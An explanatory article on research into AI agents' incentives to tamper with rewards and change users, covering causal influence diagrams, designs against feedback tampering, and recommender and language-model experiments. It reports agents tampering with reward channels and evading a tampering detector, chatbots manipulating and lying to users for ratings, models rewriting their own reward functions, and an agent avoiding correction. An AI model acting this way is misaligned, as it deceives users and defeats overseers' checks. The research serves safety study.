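# DeepMind research on AI agents' incentives to tamper with rewards and users

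## How causal diagrams show what an agent has reason to influence

A content recommender is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles a user sees next. Suppose its designers reward it for every click. It can increase its reward by predicting the user's tastes better, as the designers intended, but it can also do so by changing those tastes so that they are easier to predict or satisfy. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at several universities developed a way to check from a diagram of such a system whether it could have an incentive to change its users. They also proposed designs that remove this incentive.

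The research has three main lines. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which began in 2019, studies reward tampering, which is inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. All four authors worked at DeepMind, and Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter were also at the Australian National University. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines learning systems whose own behaviour changes the data they meet, for instance by changing their users' tastes. Its only link to DeepMind is that David Krueger and Jan Leike began the work there; Krueger's and Tegan Maharaj's institutions were in Montréal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding an agent only for effects of its actions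 that bypass a sensitive part of the world, such as a user's beliefs. Sebastian Farquhar belonged to both Oxford and DeepMind, and Ryan Carey to Oxford alone.

The common definition of an incentive in this work comes from *Agent Incentives* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021). Its other authors were Eric Langlois, Pedro Ortega and Shane Legg. Everyone but Carey was affiliated with DeepMind, and Langlois was also at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

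### From rewards to diagrams

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, a number that a reward function computes. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action given what it observes, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state of the world depends, with fixed probabilities, only on the current state and the agent's action. Each state yields a reward.

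For the recommender, the action is a post, the reward is a click, and the state includes the user's current tastes. This is already awkward, because reinforcement learning is meant to move the world into states that yield more reward, which can include changing the user's tastes. The framework also assumes that designers can assign rewards so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Everitt and colleagues set out to question that assumption in the reward tampering paper.

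A causal influence diagram is a graph of what affects what in a decision problem. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond utility nodes for its objective, and round chance nodes for everything else. The nodes are connected by arrows that never form a loop. Solid arrows show causal influence. Dotted arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent can observe when it chooses. Its policy can depend only on those observations.

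Each node in the diagram except the decision has a function that computes its value from its parents and some random noise. The decision node has no function until the agent supplies a policy. Once it does, the diagram and its functions form an ordinary causal model, which can be used to work out what would have happened if some variable had taken another value. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people choose well, but Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective.

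The recommender diagram has a decision node for the posts to show and a utility node for clicks. The user's original opinions determine a model of those opinions, and an information link makes that model available to the system when it chooses posts. The original opinions and the posts both shape the user's later, influenced opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the influenced opinions.

### The instrumental control incentive

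*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) proposed that, roughly, a system has reason to influence any variable with a directed path to utility, meaning a chain of arrows that all point forwards. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that this includes events the agent has no means to cause. For example, a chess program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, but it may have no way to bring that about.

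The 2021 paper therefore defines an instrumental control incentive, which requires that influencing the variable be both useful and possible. An agent has one over a variable $X$, in a situation where it observes $\mathrm{pa}_D$, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D\,\right].$$

Here $U$ is total utility and $d$ is some alternative decision. (The "some" is implicit in the 2021 text but explicit in Carey and colleagues.) $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that results when $X$ alone takes that value, while the agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. In the recommender example, it is the number of clicks the posts actually shown would get if the user's opinions were those that different posts would have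 produced.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, offers a more intuitive way to picture this. The agent's decision is split into two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that has every other effect. If the choice made in the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an incentive to influence $X$.

The inequality holds whether the swap lowers or raises utility. If utility falls, the agent benefits from its present influence on $X$, and if utility rises, a different influence on $X$ would have given it more utility. The condition must also hold for every optimal policy, so the agent has no incentive if the swap leaves utility unchanged under even one of them.

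The graphical test can be applied without computing these expectations. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. The path is necessary because if no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ equals $X$ and the swap changes nothing, and if no path leads from $X$ to utility, the swap changes $X$ but not utility. To show that the path is sufficient, Carey (2024), in the Oxford thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, constructs an example with an incentive for any diagram that has such a path. The decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Replacing $X$ with the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

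Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that some set of numbers compatible with the arrows produces one. The numbers in a particular case may not, because an arrow from one node to another means that the second can depend on the first, but the actual function may not depend on it. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in the reward tampering paper only to claim that an instrumental goal is absent, never that one is present.

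In the recommender diagram, clicks and influenced opinions both meet the test because they lie on a path from posts to clicks. The original opinions also affect clicks, but they don't meet the test because the system makes its decision too late to change them.

### A recommender in numbers

In an invented example, a user clicks on posts about topic A with probability 0.6 and on posts about topic B with probability 0.4. Seeing B once raises the probability for B to 0.9 without changing the probability for A. The system chooses two posts in a single decision and shows them one after the other. Its reward can come from real clicks or from a frozen model that scores each post by the user's original tastes.

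| Posts shown | Expected real clicks | Score from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| A, B | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B, A | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| B, B | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

With real clicks as the reward, the best choice is to show B twice. The system gives up 0.2 clicks in the first round to get a user who likes B more than they ever liked A. Applying the definition means keeping the two B posts but giving the user the tastes that two A posts would have produced. Expected clicks then fall from 1.3 to 0.8. Since expected clicks change and BB is the only optimal choice, the system has an incentive to influence the user's tastes.

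If the effect is weaker, so that seeing B once raises its probability only to 0.5, showing B twice earns 0.9 and showing A twice earns 1.2. The agent therefore does best by showing only A posts. Giving the user the tastes that B would have produced would not change what those posts earn, so the agent has no incentive to influence the user's tastes. In this example, the incentive appears only when the shifted probability exceeds 0.8. The diagram can't show whether it does, because the arrows are the same in both cases.

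In the right-hand column, the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, a fix that Everitt and colleagues suggest. Posts still affect tastes, but tastes no longer affect the reward, so the test rules out an incentive to influence tastes, whatever the numbers are. Here the system shows A twice. It still has an incentive to influence predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to serve content the user likes.

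For the repair to work, Everitt and colleagues warn, the model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts. They suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. In the case of the invented user, suppose the training data come from similar users, and half of the B posts in the logs went to people who had already seen one. The model would then predict 0.65 clicks for each B post, the average of 0.4 and 0.9. It would score BB at 1.3 and AA at 1.2, and the system would go back to showing B twice. The model must also stay frozen. If the designers retrain it on the user's fresh clicks, a new causal path opens from today's posts, through tastes and clicks, to tomorrow's scores.

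### Having an incentive, acting on it, and changing users without one

It takes different evidence to show that an incentive exists, that a trained system acts on it, and that a system changes its users, since one of these claims can be true when another is false.

A causal diagram shows whether an incentive exists under optimal policies in the model as drawn, so the causal relations have to be right. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know many of these relations because they built the agent and its objective. The diagram doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Whether it shows one can also depend on how much of the program is treated as the agent. Carey discusses an example from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how much reward each action will lead to and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the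 whole program is drawn as an agent that maximises reward, the future state of the world lies on the path from action to reward. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility node is the estimate itself. The program computes that estimate from the present state and the action, so the future state is no longer on the path. The program still has the same effects on the world, and any harm it does may still be finely tuned to reward. A diagram that shows no incentive is therefore reassuring only if its utility node is what training really optimises.

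Whether a trained system acts on an incentive is an empirical question. Shifting the user may be too hard to learn, or another strategy may earn more clicks. The training method can also hide the incentive, so that the learner behaves as though it were absent. In the two-round example, for instance, a system that picks each post only for its immediate click shows A both times, although showing B twice would earn more clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on when training fails to hide the incentive.

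In the remaining case, a system changes people with no incentive to do so. The contaminated model above still pushes the user towards B, even though its reward does not depend on the user's real tastes and it therefore has no instrumental control incentive over them. Carey gives a more natural example, in which the persuasive videos happen to be the ones the user would have clicked on anyway. The thesis covers such cases with a broader concept, the impact incentive, which applies to any variable that optimal behaviour shifts away from a chosen baseline, on purpose or not. Its graphical test is easier to meet because the variable and the utility must both lie downstream of the decision but need not lie on the same path.

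Krueger and colleagues think penalising any change in the user is often the worse option, because people also change their minds on hearing good arguments and evidence, and a recommender with an incentive to preserve its users' preferences would have a reason to prevent that. Carey also observes that such penalties put the user's opinions back on a path to the objective, so the system again has an incentive to control them, this time by keeping them unchanged.

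## Tampering with the reward function and with the feedback that trains it

An agent that can interfere with the process that computes its reward may not have to do its task, whereas a recommender that changes its users' tastes still has to get them to click. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this interference from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly written reward function without changing it.

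Everitt and Hutter wrote the first version of their paper in August 2019 and listed three ways to tamper: change the reward function, change the feedback that trains it, or falsify the reward function's inputs. Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna joined them for the 2021 revision, which treats feedback tampering as a form of tampering with the reward function. That makes sense for a system that learns its reward function from people. Feedback is supposed to bring the implemented reward function, which the program runs, closer to the one its designers intended, so corrupting the feedback changes the implemented function.

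Falsified inputs to the reward function need a separate remedy. Suppose an agent sees through a camera, and its reward function counts the diamonds in the picture. The agent can then get as much reward by taping a photograph of a diamond over the lens as by fetching a diamond. Belief-based rewards, which go back to a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard, are computed from the agent's current estimate of where the diamonds are instead of from the picture. An agent with an accurate model of the world predicts that the photograph will move no diamonds, so taping it up brings no reward. Finding what represents diamonds in a learned estimate is hard, because people may be unable to read the estimate, it can change as the agent learns, and it may not clearly distinguish real diamonds from fake ones.

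### An expert and a fool

The 2019 version illustrates feedback tampering with a small grid on which an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

For the user, each $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, at random, and the agent does not know which. It can ask an expert, who reports the user's true values, or a fool, who approves of everything and so reports $+1$ for both. A naive reward model takes either answer at face value. If the agent can deliver one rock and one diamond, and asking costs nothing, the results are these:

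| The user wants | Expert: reward and user value | Fool: reward | Fool: user value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diamonds only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rocks only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent therefore asks the fool. It never earns less reward by doing so, but on average the user gets no benefit.

### Four designs

Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes which reward function the agent uses to evaluate its plans. An ordinary agent at time $t$ values a future state $S_k$ at $R(S_k; \theta_k)$, using the function that will be in force at time $k$. The modified agent uses $R(S_k; \theta_t)$, the function in force now. To do this, it must be able to apply the reward function to hypothetical states. A model that only predicts future reward readings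 isn't enough, because once the agent has tampered by accident a few times, a good model will predict that tampering yields high reward.

The agent's goal can still change when feedback arrives, and the design has two forms, depending on whether the agent plans for that change. In the example of the user who wants only diamonds, suppose the implemented function starts out backwards, with $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds. The time-inconsistency-considering agent scores everything by this starting function but correctly predicts that feedback will change what it does later. Without feedback, it will deliver the rock and score 1. It would deliver both after hearing from the fool, which scores 0, and only the diamond after hearing from the expert, which scores $-1$. It therefore avoids both advisers, though the expert's truthful feedback would lower its score more. In a variant of the grid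 where the advisers chase the agent, Everitt and colleagues conclude that it would run from both until one caught it, then only from the other. Protecting its goal this way is useful against hackers and accidents, but here it keeps the user from correcting a mistake.

The time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. Delivering the rock scores 1 whether or not it meets an adviser on the way, so it has no reason to seek or avoid feedback. Its eventual goal depends on whom it happens to meet. On this grid, a wandering agent is much more likely to reach the expert, and Everitt and colleagues warn designers to ensure that correct feedback is also much more likely than incorrect feedback in real applications.

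Making an agent indifferent to changes in its reward function also has a drawback. In a thought experiment, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent can predict that the user will want no more than a million diamonds and will then try to change the agent's reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function puts no limit on diamonds.

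Direct learning ties reward to the intended function itself. The agent never observes that function and has to infer it from feedback by Bayes' rule. If its model of the advisers is right, the fool's approval tells it nothing, because the fool would have approved in any case. It would still be at even odds about both items, and delivering them would be worth 0 on average. Asking the expert is worth 1, so it asks the expert. Nor can it plan to push its own beliefs in a convenient direction, because under any policy $\pi$ the belief it expects to hold later equals the one it holds now:

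$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,P(\theta_* \mid \text{states, feedback}) \mid \pi\,\right] = P(\theta_*),$$

where $\theta_*$ stands for the intended function.

All of this depends on the agent's model of how feedback is produced. The designers have to specify this model because the agent can't learn it from experience. The agent never sees the intended reward function, so it can't check anyone's answers against it. If the designers' model treats a fool and an expert as equally reliable, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

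A counterfactual agent estimates what feedback it would have received under a different policy that its designers know to be safe. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where only the expert can be reached. The agent uses everything it has observed to predict what the expert would have said there, then passes that feedback to the naive reward model, which uses it to score the agent's real deliveries. For the user who wants only diamonds, delivering both items scores 0 and delivering the diamond alone scores 1, whatever the fool has said. The reward model can be naive because its data come from a policy that never meets the fool. The designers do need a safe policy (Everitt and colleagues suggest training one to modest competence in a sealed simulation) and a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened under it.

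Everitt and colleagues also work through a simpler example that specifies every probability. Fetching a rock always succeeds, trying to fetch a diamond succeeds one time in four, and the fool always answers "rock". The expert has already told the agent, truthfully, that the user wants diamonds. Two attempts at a diamond have an expected value of 0.5. An ordinary agent values asking the fool and then fetching a rock at 1, while the time-inconsistency-ignoring, direct learning and counterfactual agents all value it at 0 and try for diamonds.

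### What the designs assume

Scoring plans by the current reward function removes the agent's incentive to change that function only if the function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues mention a setting where this condition fails, in which programs read each other's source code before making a deal. An agent might get better terms by changing its reward function, and those terms would be better even according to the old function. A diagram would show this effect as an arrow from the reward function directly to the next state of the world.

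Direct learning and counterfactual agents also keep one incentive to influence feedback, which is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues regard this as usually desirable, since it gives the agent a reason to repair a broken channel to its user. But the diagram doesn't limit how the agent makes feedback more informative. Forceful questioning can do this too, so such an agent could have reason to press a user who would rather not answer.

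### Do the fixes carry over to users' opinions?

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that recommenders mostly do not tamper with their reward function, which is usually a fixed rule such as one point per click. Instead, they change the user, who is part of the environment. In the paper's diagram, a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect the next state (a record of recent clicks), and the state determines the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this transition tampering because opinions govern how one state leads to the next.

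According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, three of the four designs require uninformativity, meaning that the hidden quantity the agent is trying to learn must not affect the next state. But a user's opinions do affect the next state, and if they did not affect the click record, the agent could not learn about them from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the time-inconsistency-ignoring design more promising. In a recommender, this design is the frozen preference model from the earlier example, which scores posts by predicted clicks. They worry that such a model goes out of date, so that someone who became interested in politics on their own would still be shown hardly any political articles.

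Judging by the paper's own diagram, this overstates what the time-inconsistency-ignoring design can do. Applying the design means treating opinions as if they were the reward function, but the design's main assumption then forbids the diagram's arrow from opinions to the next state. An agent that ignores every future change in its goal would still gain from changing the user, because changed users click more and its present reward function counts clicks. The frozen model works for a different reason: it takes opinions off the path to reward.

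A defender of direct learning could similarly reply that the agent should treat clicks as feedback about the user's original tastes instead of maximising them. The agent would then need a correct model of how its own posts distort later clicks, which designers have to write by hand. The objection therefore holds against reusing the designs unchanged, but not against the more general strategy of changing the objective until the agent no longer gains by influencing the user. Even then, someone has to specify which changes of opinion are the user's own.

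Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets 1 point per click. A "strong left" user starts with click probabilities of 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user sees something from the opposing side, their click probability for their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, though the probability cannot exceed 0.75. This rule is a crude model of findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can harden partisans' views. They trained the recommender by Q-learning on five users, two on each side and one centrist, and then ran it 10,000 times with each user.

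The recommender settled on a three-stage strategy for partisan users. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter showing left-wing and centrist items to identify the user's type. It then showed mainly right-wing items in the second quarter, which the user rarely clicked, and mainly left-wing items in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user, who could not be polarised, got items that matched their initial tastes. The recommender also used the strategy with four users who were not in its training.

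A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user seven or eight opposing items loses about 0.3 clicks per item, or a little over two in total. If those items push the user to the cap, each of the last fifteen items gets 0.35 more clicks, or about five more in total.

A simple baseline, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whatever had done best, earned a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer policies were available with little loss of reward. But the baseline polarises people too, since about three of its ten random items come from the opposing side, and this complicates the comparison. The simulation does show an ordinary learner finding and using an incentive that its designers had made available. None of its agents used any of the four designs, so it doesn't show whether those designs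 would have helped.

### DeepMind's experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D environment, built at DeepMind, where an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks on the floor. The agent can tamper with this feedback by moving a block. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this environment for *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0, against 14.8 for an agent with a secure reward channel. Adding a penalty from a trained tampering detector did not help. The penalized agent learned to shift the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

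Their own method, decoupled approval, has the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. Suppose that tampering adds the same amount to any rating that comes in. With $k$ the rated action, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the corruption caused by the action actually taken, the expected update to the policy is proportional to

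$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\right].$$

The corruption drops out because it does not depend on $k$, and the gradient term averages to zero. In the experiment, the version that updates its policy this way tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as the agent with secure rewards, and earned 13.7. A Q-learning version tampered in 12% of episodes.

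Much of the improvement came from having agents learn from approval of each action, without planning for later rewards. These agents tampered in only 18% and 26% of episodes even without decoupling. They gathered apples as intended until they came close to a block, and then grabbed it. DeepMind's later method MONA also relies on this kind of learning.

The guarantee covers only a narrow kind of corruption, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds fall outside it. Persuasion is an obvious example, because a user whom the system has persuaded to like one sort of post will overrate that sort in particular. The fool's blanket approval also falls outside it, because a constant rating leaves nothing to learn from. The approval in the experiment also came from a network already trained on the true rewards, which is a far better judge of long-run consequences than most human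 supervisors.

### Language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it encouraged harmful plans, agreed with extreme political views and told users that a failed booking had gone through.

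Some of these behaviours are clearer cases of feedback tampering than others. Agreeing with people who already want agreement exploits the way they already rate, which is closer to reward gaming. Lying about a booking corrupts the information the user relies on to give a rating. The clearest case is the conversations in which the model steered undecided users towards a harmful choice that would put them in a better mood when they next gave feedback. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

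In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. This is evidence against the idea that correct feedback will prevail if it is common enough. A learner that can distinguish between the people giving it feedback can give each person what they reward, and a reward model trained on the same ratings could learn the same distinction without any incentive to tamper. However, the simulation made recognition easy, because the background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot.

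Williams and colleagues also tried mixing safety data into the training, which barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes taught the model subtler manipulation.

Language models have also tampered with the reward function itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of experiments, describes a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened in less than 1% of trials on tasks held out from training, but neither retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review notes that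 such a series of tasks may never arise naturally. The other study it considers on this topic, by Bondarenko and colleagues in 2025, found reasoning models gaming the specification of their tasks, a broader category than tampering. The review rates the two studies together as a consistent but weak positive signal.

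## How short-sighted training hides the incentive to change users

Training can hide an incentive to change users, as it does for the two-round recommender that picks each post only for its immediate click. Krueger and colleagues found that changing the training procedure can remove this protection, even if the objective stays the same.

### Shift that a system causes

Machine learning methods typically assume that the data a system encounters in use come from the same distribution as its training data. That assumption fails when a crash predictor trained on summer driving is used on snowy roads, but there the weather causes the shift. When a system's own behaviour changes the data, the change is called auto-induced distributional shift. Such a shift can be welcome, as when the predictor warns drivers and they brake in time to avoid the crashes it predicted.

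In a recommender, the shift can be in who uses the system. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. The shift can also be in what users want. People who have already seen a fake news story tend to rate it as more accurate, and Krueger and colleagues presume that their interest in such stories grows too. Either change can raise the system's measured accuracy without making it any better at predicting its original users.

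Language models can set off a similar loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce those beliefs in what they write, and then learn from the reinforced beliefs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a related case, in which developers retrain a model on the outputs users prefer while those outputs change users' preferences. These loops can run without any incentive to influence people, because they only require models to keep learning from what people write and choose.

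Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive simply because the behaviour is too hard for it to learn. Good behaviour therefore does not prove that the incentive is hidden, and a more capable learner might pursue it.

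Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", a programmers' term for small checks on individual parts of a program. The tests are so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### Two tests of short-sightedness

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, without observing what it did before, and its reward depends on both its current and its previous action:

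| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's immediate reward by 1/2, whatever it did last, but lowers its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating represents a recommender changing its users, which means giving up some reward now for more later. A myopic learner, which credits each action only with its immediate reward, should defect. The designers want defection in this test, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails.

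The other test is a prediction task. At each step the learner guesses two random numbers, both with mean 0. The second has variance 1. The first has variance $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, in which case it is exactly 0. (The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers.) The learner's loss is its squared error, so guessing 0 for both minimizes the expected loss at the current step. Guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected error on that number and removes an expected error of $\sigma^2$ on the first number at the next step. Over time this reduces the total error whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, but a learner that considers only its current error should keep guessing 0.

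Plain learners almost always passed both tests. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method that engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a learner changes after each step. It adds an outer loop around ordinary training:

1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The program scores every learner. In the unit tests, the score is the learner's performance at the last step of the interval.
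3. The program overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including everything they have learned.
4. It makes small random changes to the learners' settings, and training resumes.

Each learner is still myopic, but copying favours behaviour that is beneficial over the whole interval. Suppose one learner has always cooperated and another has always defected. At the last step the cooperator receives a reward of 0 and the defector −1/2, so the cooperator is more likely to survive. Ordinary training pushes every learner towards defection, but copying multiplies those that happen to cooperate. Larger populations are more likely to contain such learners, and shorter intervals give more rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that large populations with short intervals often failed.

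Some populations failed even with an interval of one step, where the program scores only a single reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and so benefits from that earlier choice. In their example, one of five steady cooperators switches to defection. It earns 1/2, and the program copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 but the original earns −1/2. One step later, both earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and the program begins to turn the defectors back into cooperators.

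Two control experiments support this account. In one, a different outer loop maximised total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. The other used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, so only the correlation could mislead the learner. In three of the first five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

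If both previous actions were equally likely, the Q-learner would value defection at 0 and cooperation at −1/2, and would choose to defect. But it usually repeats its last action. When it switches to defection, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 at each further step, which lowers its estimate for defection until cooperation has the higher estimate again. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07. Ten of 30 runs failed, counting the first five. Every failure depended on a special start, in which the researchers gave the agent one false memory of a bad defection and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that giving future rewards no weight does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it does not show that Q-learning often fails in this way.

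### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the program draws a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict which article each type of user will click, and puts one article at the top. That user type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, so the recommender's choices affect who uses the system. They also affect what users want, because a user type's interest in a kind of article grows a little each time the recommender puts that kind at the top for them.

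Each trial had 20 learners, which began with identical user populations in separate copies of the simulation. In 20 trials, an outer loop of population-based training copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. Another 20 matching trials ran without it. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and within a few hundred steps a single type usually made up the whole audience.

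In the simulation, recommendations change users with or without the outer loop. Better predictions can also speed up the change, since loyalty grows with interest in the top article. Comparing equally accurate learners therefore gives better evidence that the outer loop revealed an incentive. Above 60% accuracy, learners with population-based training caused more shift than equally accurate learners without it. At low accuracy they caused less, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than people's interests. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reused this simulation in 2022 to test path-specific objectives.

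Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. When a learner cooperates, its sacrifice then improves the score of the rival that arrives next. If there are more environments than steps between rounds of copying, no learner returns to the same environment before the next round.

In the unit tests, this method reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain learners, except that populations of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented all the Q-learning failures. But in the news simulation it had no significant effect on the shift that population-based training caused, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable for the simulation because the user populations grow apart, so a learner that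 moves between them keeps meeting users who need different recommendations. A real platform would have the same difficulty, and its groups of users might also influence one another, while the method assumes that they don't.

### MONA: short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Plain myopic training is poorly suited to the many useful tasks that require some sacrifice now for a later result. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposed letting an overseer supply the foresight. Sebastian Farquhar led the project and was also the first author of the 2022 work on path-specific objectives. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired plan whose steps would not succeed separately.

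Instead of maximising expected total reward, a MONA agent in state $s_i$ chooses

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \,\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

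The paper's theorem uses the instrumental control incentive. In its diagram, action $a_i$ leads to state $s_i$, which leads to $s_{i+1}$ and so on, and each state affects the reward at that step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, all these rewards are utility nodes, so a path runs from the action through every later state to a utility node, and the agent can have an incentive to control every state and reward from step $i$ onwards. For a MONA agent, only $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ are utility nodes, so it can have an incentive to control those two and the state $s_i$, but nothing later.

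In the invented two-round recommender, the topic the agent shows depends on the overseer. Topic A earns 0.6 clicks in the first round and topic B earns 0.4, but showing B raises the most clicks available in the second round from 0.6 to 0.9. An overseer who objects to reshaping the user's tastes gives B no credit for that increase, so the agent shows A. An overseer who only forecasts clicks scores B at 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and A at 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the agent shows B. MONA restricts the agent to plans that its overseer can foresee and likes, which protects users only if the overseer cares about what happens to them. Farquhar and colleagues note that the frozen preference model from Everitt and colleagues is a special case of MONA, with the environment's own reward removed.

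### Writing easy tests and blocking the camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another copy of the model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

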